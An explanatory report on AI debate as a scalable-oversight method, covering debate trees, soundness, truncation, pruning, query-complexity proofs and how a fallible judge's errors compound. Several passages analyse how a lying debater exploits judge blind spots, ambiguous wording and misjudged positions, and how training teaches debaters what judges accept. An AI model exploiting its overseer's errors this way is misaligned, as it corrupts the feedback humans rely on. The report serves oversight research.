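# Truncating AI debates when the judge can err: soundness and cost

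## What is a debate protocol, and what does it mean to truncate or prune one?

AI debate is a method for checking an AI system's work when the checker, a person or a weaker model, could not do that work alone. It is part of research on scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably.

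In debate, a second AI system helps reduce a hard question to one a person can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that submits a large change to a software project. A reviewing model objects that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it line by line, and the reviewer disputes a single library call. After two more replies, they disagree only about which version of the library runs in production. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the code.

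### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the original game. It has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

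The judge can simply be told to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The zero-sum reward matters because the debaters have to check each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but argued against it because two debaters with a shared interest could settle on a consistent lie that neither would have a reason to expose.

In their running example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Switching answers also counts as defeat. If Alice had replied "no, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

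Developers would run such debates during training and use the verdict as the reward. After training, they can stop after the second step and take the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines this use of debate by comparing the reward labels that a weak judge gives a stronger model's answers with and without a debate. The hope that this approach works rests on a claim, which Irving and colleagues present as empirical, that it is harder to lie in the debate game than to refute a lie.

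In many later protocols, one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, challenges it. Alice also supplies a decomposition, meaning that she divides her claim into subclaims and answers each one. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "a majority must be true", then combines those answers into an answer to the original claim.

### The debate tree

The debate tree contains every argument and counterargument that could follow from the opening claim. Each possible statement is a branch, and each possible reply is a branch growing from it. An actual debate is a single path from the root to a tip.

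Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Whether an opening move is good depends on all the games that could follow it, far too many for anyone to examine. Yet one game between two strong players is evidence about the move, and even a novice can count the score at the end. A debate works the same way if the debaters are strong. As Buhl and colleagues explain, good debaters foresee how the argument would go on the branches they do not take, and so choose the branch that suits them best. The path is informative because of the alternatives that each side considered and rejected. Two weak debaters could follow an equally long path and tell the judge very little. (For ideal debaters and a judge who never errs, the theory is generous: debate can settle every question in the large complexity class PSPACE.)

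Suppose Alice splits every claim into ten subclaims, for six levels. The full tree has $10^6$ claims at the bottom, so a judge who checked them all would answer a million questions. In one debate, Alice states ten subclaims at each level, sixty in total, and Bob picks one of the ten each time. The judge then answers a single question, about the last claim Bob picked. In general, as Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a tree with $q$ subclaims per step and depth $d$ has $q^d$ claims at the bottom. Nobody writes this tree out in advance, and Alice usually produces each level only when the debate reaches it.

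Buhl and colleagues use the full tree as a standard of comparison. They imagine a process that lists every argument and counterargument and consults a judge on every path. It would take far too much work to run, but they suppose it would mostly reach true answers. A debate protocol is good if it reaches the same or nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work.

A long argument can produce a shallow tree. Alice can state the result she has reached halfway through a chain of reasoning, and Bob can say which half he disputes. Repeating this ten times narrows a chain of 1,024 steps to one.

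### Completeness and soundness

A trustworthy debate protocol is both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest defender of a correct answer wins whatever the challenger does. It is sound if an honest challenger defeats the defender of a wrong answer with a stated probability, whatever the defender tries. A protocol that isn't complete can reject correct answers, and training with one that isn't sound can reward wrong answers.

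Suppose Alice claims that all eight footnotes in an essay support the sentences they belong to. Bob names one footnote, and the judge, who we assume for now never errs, looks up only that source instead of all eight. If all eight footnotes are good, Alice wins whichever one Bob names, so completeness holds with certainty. If one footnote is bad and Bob knows which, he names it and Alice loses, so soundness also holds with certainty.

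If Bob does not know which footnote is bad and draws one at random, a dishonest Alice loses with probability only 1/8. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define the two guarantees as follows: the judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least $c$ and a wrong claim with probability at most $s$, where $c$ is above one half and $s$ is below it. Running several debates and taking the majority verdict then widens the gap between $c$ and $s$. Bob's random choice does not meet this condition because $s$ is 7/8, so a majority vote over many debates would almost always accept the false claim. Requiring Alice to win every debate restores soundness, and eighteen debates would expose her with a probability of about 91%. But eighteen lookups are more work than reading all eight footnotes, so random choice saves nothing here. It can save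 a great deal of work when a false conclusion requires many false subclaims, because a random draw is then likely to land on one.

Guarantees also differ in strength. The 2023 definition requires an honest debater with modest computing power to beat a dishonest one with unlimited power. In the prover-estimator protocol of 2025, soundness holds on average over a collection of questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on which strategy Alice has adopted. Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for their protocol. On each question, Bob has a single strategy that works against any Alice, provided the debates are repeated often enough. This difference matters for training because, with an average guarantee, a debater can still gain by lying on a small share of questions.

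### Cutting from below and cutting from the side

Truncation and pruning both leave part of a debate tree unexamined. Truncation means ending a line of argument early and letting the judge decide the claim it has reached. Pruning means skipping whole branches. In the tree with ten subclaims and six levels, stopping after three levels is truncation, and following only one of Alice's ten subclaims is pruning.

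Truncating the debate after three levels makes the judge's question harder, because the judge must decide a claim that rests on a thousand smaller claims without seeing any of them. Pruning leaves the judge's question as easy as before, but the outcome depends on which branches Bob chooses. If a single claim at the bottom of the tree is false and Bob knows where it is, he can choose the branches that lead to it. If he picks at random at every level, he finds it once in a million debates. Sometimes neither debater can feasibly find the false claim, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

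The holiday debate illustrates both pruning and truncation. The debaters prune it by never mentioning that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer, which does no harm as long as neither could have won by raising those points. Truncation needs more care. A judge who stopped the debate after the opening answers might choose Bali. The next statement, about the passport, would change the choice to Alaska, and the one after that, about the expedited service, would change it back. The judge might feel quite sure each time. For this reason, Irving and colleagues let the debate end when a debater resigns rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements, and distrusting the set-up if late statements still change that opinion.

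Any real debate has a length limit, so its rules need to cover questions that would take longer than that to settle. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and justifies it. In a Go-like game with a limit of 100 moves, Alice could claim that the position takes too long to resolve. Bob then tries to win within 100 moves while Alice tries to hold out. If she succeeds, she has shown that the truncated debate cannot settle the matter. The rule needs care, because debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won.

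### A judge who is only approximately right

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theory assumed a judge with limited power who never makes mistakes. Real judges make at least three kinds of mistakes.

A judge may be slightly off on every claim. Suppose the judge grades claims from 0 to 1 and is always within 0.05 of the correct grade. A claim that deserves 0.80 may get 0.77, and one that deserves 0.30 may get 0.34. Errors this small can reverse the verdict when one answer deserves 0.80 and its rival 0.78, but not when the correct grades are far apart.

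Another judge may make errors that are independent each time it is asked. For example, a tired rater who clicks the wrong button once in twenty cases will probably answer correctly if asked about the same claim again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues modeled a fallible judge this way in 2023, treating every answer as an independent random draw. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* likewise represents the human judge as a source of random answers, and a protocol can overcome that randomness only by asking often enough. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over the course of training.

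Persistent errors recur whenever the same claim comes up. For example, someone who already believes a false statement may reject a valid argument against it each time they hear it. Psychologists call this belief bias, and Irving and colleagues list it among their main worries. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that the biases of human evaluators can cause systematic errors in oversight. Asking the same person again does not correct these errors. A majority vote among several judges might, but only if most of them do not share the bias.

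Persistent errors are worse than their frequency suggests, because debaters learn from whatever wins. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. The liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the game, which allowed only non-black pixels and so kept the honest debater from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Whatever the cause, the liar found a weakness in the judge and exploited it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts something similar for research by AI agents, where optimisation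 would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Because human time is expensive, the judge in most training debates may also be a model that imitates human verdicts. Such a judge can err because the human verdicts are wrong or because the model predicts them incorrectly.

### What a cut can save

Four costs matter when comparing protocols, and a protocol can be cheap on one and ruinous on another.

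| Cost | What one counts |
|---|---|
| Questions to the judge | Claims that a human or weaker model must decide |
| Text read | The part of the written debate that the judge must look at |
| Debaters' computation | The work that an honest debater needs in order to win |
| Repeated debates | Runs needed before a lie is likely to lose |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) were mainly concerned with the number of questions the judge must answer. They considered tasks such as drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and paying an expert to read the whole document for one training label is impractical. Their protocols need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the document, but the debaters must write out the complete argument. Li and colleagues note that on a decomposition tree this approach reduces the judge's questions to one, while the computation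 still grows like $q^d$. In the example above, the judge would answer one question and the debaters would work through on the order of a million claims.

The amount of text the judge reads can differ from the length of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only the bits the judge inspects and set no limit on the debate's length. Irving and colleagues had earlier imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, this limit need not weaken the judge, just as a Go novice can judge a game by checking each move against the rules and then looking at the final board. But they suspected that human judges would make more mistakes under such a limit.

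OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the original paper, acknowledges that models trained to debate use more computation than models trained to answer directly, so debate could lose out to less safe methods that need less computation. The prover-estimator work of 2025 therefore measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's. An honest challenger should not need vastly more than the liar it faces.

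Repetition is the drawback that interacts most directly with a fallible judge. If Alice must win all eighteen footnote debates, and the judge wrongly rejects a good footnote once in fifty lookups, at random, then an honest Alice loses at least one debate about 30% of the time. The repetitions that catch a dishonest Alice therefore also make an honest one more likely to fail. A different rule for combining the verdicts would change the balance between these two effects, but it wouldn't remove the error. Which branches can a protocol leave unopened, and how early can it stop, if honesty is to remain the winning strategy for both debaters when the judge is only approximately right?

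## How much of a debate can be cut when the judge never errs?

Removing the judge's mistakes isolates the effect of cutting a debate. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fixed computer program that takes in the question and the debate and outputs one bit, true or false. The program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can compute anything. Here, capping every debate at the same number of rounds probably reduces the power of debate a great deal, while capping how much of the debate the judge reads reduces it almost not at all.

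### What a fixed number of rounds gives up

$H(q)$ is the judge's verdict on a question $q$ with no debate. If Alice may first make a statement $x$, she wins when there is an $x$ with $H(q,x)=1$. If Bob may then reply with $y$, she needs an $x$ for which $H(q,x,y)=1$ for every $y$. Each further statement adds another "there is" ($\exists$) or "for every" ($\forall$) to the condition.

| Statements in the debate | Alice wins if | Questions that perfect play settles |
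|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)=1$ | P |
| 1 | $\exists x:\ H(q,x)=1$ | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1$ | level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy |
| $n$, the same for all questions | $n$ alternating quantifiers | level $n$ of the polynomial hierarchy |
| growing polynomially with the question | polynomially many quantifiers | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a supplied proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. The polynomial hierarchy continues this sequence upwards. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves, and simulating exponentially many steps of a process whose state always has a short description.

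These results date from 1976, long before AI debate. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with the result for a fixed number of rounds, and Chandra and Stockmeyer with the one for PSPACE. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debate research in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. A computer can find the winner under perfect play by backtracking through every possible line of debate, reusing the same memory so that it never has to hold more than one transcript.

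A developer who caps every debate at six statements can therefore settle only the questions on level 6, even with perfect debaters and a perfect judge. Complexity theorists expect that longer debates could settle more questions, but nobody has proved it. If any two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above would equal them too.

The loss applies to whole classes of questions, but a cap may do no harm on a particular question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees in which one player wants a high final value and the other a low one. The players argue about whether the value is at most 4, and they may make only two moves. In one tree, the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so the deeper branches don't matter. In the other tree, the true value is 5, but establishing that takes a third move. The low player can avoid the deep branch only by moving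 to a 10, which is worse for that player, so the high player can steer into the deep branch and show that two moves are too few.

### Counting primes by halving

Counting primes shows what the additional rounds are for. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. Irving and colleagues have her split the range in half and state a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

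| Round | Alice's counts for the two halves | Correct counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32: 11, 33–64: 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48: 4, 49–64: 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–56: 2, 57–64: 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–52: 1, 53–56: 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–50: 0, 51–52: 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 6 | 51: 1, 52: 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

After six rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge checks it, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done six additions and one primality test. If Alice had started with 18 and given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

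Debate saves far more work when the numbers are big. Counting the primes up to $2^{100}$ takes 100 rounds, 100 additions and one test, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of $2^{50}$ steps, or about a million billion. But the rounds are necessary. If the debate stopped after ten, Alice and Bob would still be arguing about a range of $2^{90}$ numbers, and the judge would have no way to count the primes in it. Splitting each range into more parts shortens the debate, but even with 1,000 parts per round, three rounds would leave about $10^{21}$ numbers.

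The halving that narrowed a chain of 1,024 steps to one also settles disputes about a long simulation, as long as each step is deterministic. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how much work this takes for a computation that runs for $T$ steps, uses $S$ bits of memory and may consult human judgement. The honest debaters' work grows like $T \log T$. The judge's work grows like $S \log T$, because Alice writes out the entire memory at every midpoint. For a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, she writes about 20 snapshots, or 200,000 bits.

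### Writing everything down and checking one step

A liar can also exploit vague wording in a halving debate by choosing whichever meaning fits an objection. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, one too many. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, and then to a claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That count is correct if the range includes 5, but then 5 has been counted in both halves. If the range excludes 5, the count is wrong.

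In what Barnes and colleagues called cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a separate copy of the liar what "between" means. The copy answers without access to the coming objection, so it can't adapt its answer. In their example, the copy's answer is that the range starts above 5, which makes the count of two false. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, because the copies can answer questions about a computation far too long for anyone to write down. It is easy to do with language models, by giving the same model the question with the later messages removed.

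When the computation is short enough to write down, Alice can commit herself without any copies. She writes out the whole computation before Bob speaks, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks that step. The 2023 paper gives a protocol of this kind and still calls it cross-examination, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. The judge no longer has to handle memory snapshots. In the million-step example, the judge needs only the material that the disputed step uses and a 20-bit number to locate that step.

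### How few bits the judge has to read

In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity (DQC), an exact measure of how much the judge has to read. For a function $f$ that assigns yes or no to every $n$-bit question, DQC$(f)$ is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to be certain of the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well. The judge chooses each bit based on the bits already read, and the count includes bits of both the question and the debate.

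Their main tool applies to any $f$ that a circuit can compute. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1 (an AND gate). If the circuit has $s$ gates, then, with logarithms to base 2,

$$\text{DQC}(f) \le \log s + 3.$$

The proof is a short debate. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob disagrees.

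1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes down the number of one gate.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes $\log s$ bits.
4. The judge reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which takes three more bits.
5. Bob wins if the gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has pointed to the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

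If the circuit outputs 0, Alice writes the correct values and wins wherever Bob points. If it outputs 1, she must either write the correct final value, which contradicts her claim, or write a false one. If she writes a false one, Bob points to the first gate with a wrong value, in the order the circuit computes them. He wins because that gate's inputs are correct and its output is not.

For a circuit of a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The judge therefore reads 23 bits and leaves at least 999,997 of Alice's million entries unread. For a circuit of a billion gates, the judge would read 33 bits.

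The judge may need many more reads if Alice and Bob instead follow a single path through the circuit, starting at the final gate and working backwards. At an AND gate that Alice says outputs 0, she names an input that is 0. At an OR gate that she says outputs 0, Bob names an input that he says is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads every move and then that bit, so the number of reads is the depth of the circuit plus one. If the million gates form 1,000 layers, the judge may need 1,001 reads instead of 23. In a shallow circuit, following a path can take slightly fewer reads. A tree of 1,023 gates in ten layers needs 11 instead of 13.

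Cross-examination can also be applied to the judge's own computation. Let Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate that a polynomial-time judge would read in full. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the computation that judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a gate. A new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's circuit has $m$ gates, the new judge needs $\log m + 3$ reads. Since $m$ is polynomial in $n$, $O(\log n)$ reads are enough for everything in PSPACE.

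The full theorem is an equivalence:

$$\text{PSPACE/poly} = \{f : \text{DQC}(f) \le O(\log n)\}.$$

"/poly" means that the computer may also use a reference text of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length. If debate can settle something efficiently, it can do so with a judge who reads on the order of $\log n$ bits.

The constant matters in practice. According to the 2026 paper's illustration of the theorem, the judge needs only around 20 reads for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That is close to the minimum, but if the original judge's circuit had $n^3$ gates, the construction would take about 63 reads. This is still very few, but the number depends on how complicated the original judge's procedure is. Repeating the construction on the new judge would not reduce the number further, because naming a gate in the new judge's circuit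 can take as many bits as the judge already reads.

### Deleting rounds that the judge never reads

The other half of the equivalence is that if the judge reads few bits, the problem must lie in PSPACE/poly. This is hard to prove because DQC allows a debate of any length, even an exponential one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by deleting rounds, each of which is one bit from each debater.

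Suppose a judge reads ten bits of a debate. The first position is fixed, and each later position depends only on the bits already read. Across all possible questions and debates, the judge can therefore read at most $1+2+4+\dots+512 = 1{,}023$ different positions. If the debate has a million rounds, nearly all of them lie outside that set, so it seems the debaters could skip them.

Rounds the judge never reads can be skipped, even though later moves may depend on them. Suppose the judge never reads round 5, but Alice's winning strategy is to write in round 6 the opposite of what Bob wrote in round 5. If round 5 is skipped, she can pretend that Bob wrote 0, write 1 in round 6, and carry on from there. Her strategy wins whatever Bob writes in round 5, including 0, so it still wins. An honest Bob can invent Alice's missing move in the same way. A dishonest debater gains nothing, because the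 judge reads the same positions as before and every shortened debate corresponds to a possible longer one.

Repeating this leaves a debate of at most $2^{\ell}$ rounds, where $\ell$ is the number of bits the judge reads. When $\ell$ is a constant multiple of $\log n$, the number of rounds is polynomial. The judge's choices of what to read next then fit into a table of polynomial length. This table can serve as the reference text, so the problem lies in PSPACE/poly.

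The lemma permits deleting only those rounds that the judge would not read in any possible debate. In the circuit debate, the judge reads just three of Alice's million entries, but she has to include them all because Bob could point to any of them. To leave out the unread entries, she would have to know in advance where Bob was going to point, and she could then put her lie somewhere else. The imagined reply also depends on Alice having a strategy that wins against every reply. If it won against only nine replies in ten, she might imagine one that defeats it.

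### Why the judge cannot read much less

Counting positions also gives a minimum number of reads. Suppose the answer depends on every bit of the question, as with parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). The judge must then read each of the $n$ bits in at least one possible debate. Across all possible debates, $\ell$ reads can reach fewer than $2^{\ell}$ positions, so $\ell$ must be more than $\log n$. For a million bits, that means at least 20 reads. A circuit for parity needs 999,999 gates, each of which computes whether its two inputs differ, so cross-examination settles the question with 23 reads, at most three more than the minimum.

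For other problems, the gap between the minimum and the best known protocol may be wider, but proving it would be hard. A proof that a problem in NP needs at least $\log n + 6$ reads would imply that its circuits need at least $8n$ gates. The best such lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about $5n$, and improving it is a long-standing open problem.

The 2026 paper proves that sampling at random, as pollsters do, saves the judge at most a few reads. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, a randomised judge who is wrong at most a third of the time still needs at least $\log n - 3$ reads, or 17 for a million bits. The proof uses pairs of questions that differ in a single bit and have opposite answers. Alice argues as she honestly would on one question in the pair, and Bob argues as he honestly would on the other. The resulting transcript could have arisen from either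 question, so the judge can only tell them apart by reading the bit in which they differ. For any given outcome of the judge's coin flips, fewer than $\log n - 3$ reads can reach less than an eighth of the question's bits. For any pair that differs in one of the other bits, the judge gives both questions the same verdict and is wrong about one of them, so the error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than a third.

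This result depends on counting the bits of the question. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) let the judge read the question freely and counted only the bits it read from the debate. They proved that a randomised judge then needs only a constant number of bits for any problem in PSPACE. With good play, this judge always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most half the time. The debaters must encode their statements with an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference between two statements over many positions, so a few random samples will probably detect it. Drucker later shortened the encoding, so that the total length of the debate grows only slightly faster than the size of the original judge's circuit.

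A random judge can therefore save a lot when the question is short and the debate is long, but whether this helps with human judges is doubtful. The proof by Condon and colleagues relies on the PCP theorem, a result about checking specially encoded proofs by reading a few bits. As the 2023 paper points out, that theorem fails when a computation can consult a black box, meaning something one can question but not inspect, such as human judgement. Cross-examination doesn't have this problem. Alice writes down the answer she expects the human to give at each step, Bob points to one of them, and the human answers the question for that step.

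### What the proofs take for granted

All the DQC results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. This assumption is harmless in the circuit debate, because a laptop can evaluate a million gates almost instantly. But for the hardest problems in PSPACE, an honest debater may need an exponentially long computation to find the winning move. The 2023 protocols avoid this problem by covering only computations that the debaters can write out in full, and they still require Bob to know which step is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

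The proofs also assume that everyone knows the procedure for checking an answer. Cross-examining a judge requires a circuit for that judge, and nobody has one for a lawyer deciding whether a clause is fair. If the judge is a large language model, the circuit exists but is enormous, and the debaters may not have access to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many reads debate needs in such cases. The number of bits read is an imperfect measure of human time. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 reads only locate the gate, which software could do. A step in a legal argument, by contrast, may take an expert an hour.

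Finally, the judge must read and reason without error. Efficient protocols are sensitive to mistakes because they give the judge little else to rely on. A judge who misreads one digit of the number Bob wrote down will check the wrong gate, where a lying Alice's entries may be consistent.

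## What does a judge's error do when a debate is stopped early?

Irving and colleagues end a debate when a debater resigns, not when the judge feels sure, because each new statement in the holiday example can reverse the judge's opinion. A rule that ended the debate once the judge was, say, 75% sure could end it before anyone mentioned a passport. It would also reward debaters for statements that sound convincing only until the other side replies.

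A debater who resigns loses, so Bob has no reason to resign while he has a winning reply. His resignation is therefore evidence that none of the replies he could still have made would win, but the judge's confidence is based only on the statements made so far.

The resignation rule depends on what Bob knows. If he has never heard of expedited passports, he resigns too early and a wrong answer wins. The rule prevents errors that one more statement would correct, so it also fails if nothing can persuade the judge. A judge who is certain that no passport ever arrives in two weeks will reject Bob's reply however he puts it, so an honest Bob may as well resign.

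A length limit brings back the correctable errors, because the debate stops even if a debater still has a winning reply. The judge then has to estimate how the rest of the debate would have gone. The harm from a bad estimate depends on how large the error is and where it occurs in the debate tree.

### When small errors stay small

Let $v(p)$ be the correct score of a position $p$ in the debate, from 0 to 1. This is the score Alice would get if both debaters argued perfectly from $p$ to the natural end of the debate. Let $J(p)$ be the score the judge gives if the debate stops at $p$. Suppose the judge is never off by more than $\varepsilon$:

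$$|J(p)-v(p)|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{at every position where the debate may stop.}$$

Then perfect play in the shortened debate gives the opening claim a score within $\varepsilon$ of its correct score.

The proof works backwards from the stopping points. Suppose it is Alice's turn. Her possible moves have correct scores $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and the shortened debate gives them scores $b_1,\dots,b_k$, each within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. If move $i$ is truly the best, then

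$$\max_j b_j \;\ge\; b_i \;\ge\; a_i-\varepsilon \;=\; \max_j a_j-\varepsilon.$$

Swapping the $a$'s and $b$'s shows that the shortened debate also cannot overstate her best score by more than $\varepsilon$. The same argument works for Bob with the inequalities reversed, because he chooses the lowest score instead of the highest. Applying this argument to each turn, working backward, extends the bound to the opening claim.

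Here is a small case with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, in which Alice chooses an argument, Bob chooses a reply, and the debate stops.

| Alice's argument | Bob's reply | Correct score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Cost | 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Safety | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Safety | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

With correct scores, Bob can limit Alice to 0.70 if she argues from cost and to 0.60 if she argues from safety, so she argues from cost and gets 0.70. With the judge's scores, these numbers become 0.74 and 0.64. She still argues from cost, and the result is 0.04 too high.

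The number of turns doesn't change how much the judge's error can affect the result, because each debater selects one score and passes it back unchanged. If the debate instead added ten scores together, errors of 0.05 in each could add up to 0.5. The debaters' own mistakes do accumulate. If every move can fall short of the best one by 0.02, Alice's four moves can lower the final score by 0.08, and Bob's four can raise it by the same amount. With the judge's error of 0.05 included, the result can be off by 0.13.

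The bound also gives the margin that guarantees a correct verdict. If the judge accepts claims that score above one half, the correct score must differ from one half by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a claim whose correct score is 0.56 will get at least 0.51 and pass, but one whose correct score is 0.54 might get 0.49 and fail. When the judge compares two answers, the two errors can go in opposite directions, so the correct scores must differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, or 0.10 in this example. An answer whose correct score is 0.80 is sure to beat one at 0.69, but might lose to one at 0.72.

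The premise is much stronger than it looks, because it has to hold at every position where the debate may stop. A judge who is accurate on average can still be badly wrong at a few positions, and a dishonest debater will try to reach them. Testing a random sample cannot rule out such positions. If a developer checks 1,000 positions and finds no large error, the true rate of large errors could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 positions in a tree with a million stopping points.

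The premise also requires the judge to predict arguments that nobody has made. In the holiday debate, a judge who stops after "Bali" has to allow for a passport problem they have not thought of. Finally, the bound is useless for a judge who answers only yes or no. Each wrong answer is off by 1, the largest error possible, so how often and where the judge errs matters instead of the size of the errors.

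### One judge and two debate trees

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of final positions, and Alice defends a false answer against Bob. Alice speaks first, and each debater takes four turns with three possible moves per turn. The tree therefore has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ final positions, and the judge misjudges about 66 of them. Whether Alice can exploit these errors depends on how many ways Bob has to refute her.

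Suppose first that every reply refutes her, so that Bob deserves to win at all 6,561 final positions. To win, Alice must reach a point where the judge would misjudge all three of Bob's last replies. The chance of this at any one point is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. With three moves to choose from, her chance on her last turn is about three in a million. If $p$ is her chance with a certain number of turns left, one more turn each changes it to

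$$1-(1-p^3)^3 \approx 3p^3,$$

which is far smaller than $p$. After four turns each, her chance is about $10^{-143}$. The judge still misjudges about 66 positions, but Bob can steer around them.

Now suppose that only one of Bob's three replies refutes each of her moves, and that the other two lose him the debate. He no longer has a choice. Alice still has three moves on each of her four turns, so she can steer the debate to any of $3^4 = 81$ final positions. The judge should award all 81 to Bob. Alice wins if the judge misjudges even one of them, which has probability

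$$1-0.99^{81}\approx 56\%.$$

The table gives her chance of winning for shorter debates too, and adds the case in which two of Bob's three replies refute her.

| Turns each | All three replies refute her | Two replies refute her | One reply refutes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| 2 | $8\times10^{-17}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 8.6% |
| 3 | $2\times10^{-48}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ | 23.8% |
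| 4 | $10^{-143}$ | $10^{-25}$ | 55.7% |

The errors grow as the debate gets longer unless there is a spare refutation, and one is enough to make them shrink. Without a spare, a fifth turn would raise Alice's chance from 56% to 91%. To keep her chance at 5% in the four-turn debate, the judge could misjudge only about one position in 1,600, and each additional turn would require the judge to err a third as often.

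The prime-counting debate is of the fragile kind. If Alice claims 19 primes from 1 to 64 instead of 18, she can give a correct count for one half of the range in each round and add one to the other, so Bob has only one false count to dispute. She can therefore end the debate at any of the 46 non-primes in the range, and she needs only one that the judge mistakes for a prime, perhaps 51. If the judge makes this mistake for 1% of non-primes, independently, she has a 37% chance of finding one. Having only one false count per round makes the debate very efficient when the judge never errs, but it also means Bob can't steer the debate away from a number the judge gets wrong.

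These calculations assume that Bob knows the right replies, that the errors are independent and fixed in advance, and that both debaters can foresee them. They also assume that the judge never errs in Bob's favour. If a wrong reply ends the debate and the judge mistakenly awards it to Bob 1% of the time, the 56% falls to about 53%.

Alice's ability to foresee the judge's verdict matters much more. If she cannot predict it at all, she wins only 1% of the fragile debates. If she can foresee it only on her last turn, she chooses among three final positions and wins 3%. If she can foresee it from two turns before the end, she wins 8.6%. Each improvement in her model of the judge therefore gives her the same advantage as another row in the table. Training teaches debaters what the judge accepts, so a 1% error rate measured with untrained debaters could badly understate the danger.

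An honest Alice faces the same risk, so a fragile tree weakens completeness as well as soundness. If her answer is correct but only one of her moves survives each challenge, Bob can look for a misjudged position among the 81 he can reach.

### Games in which looking further ahead makes decisions worse

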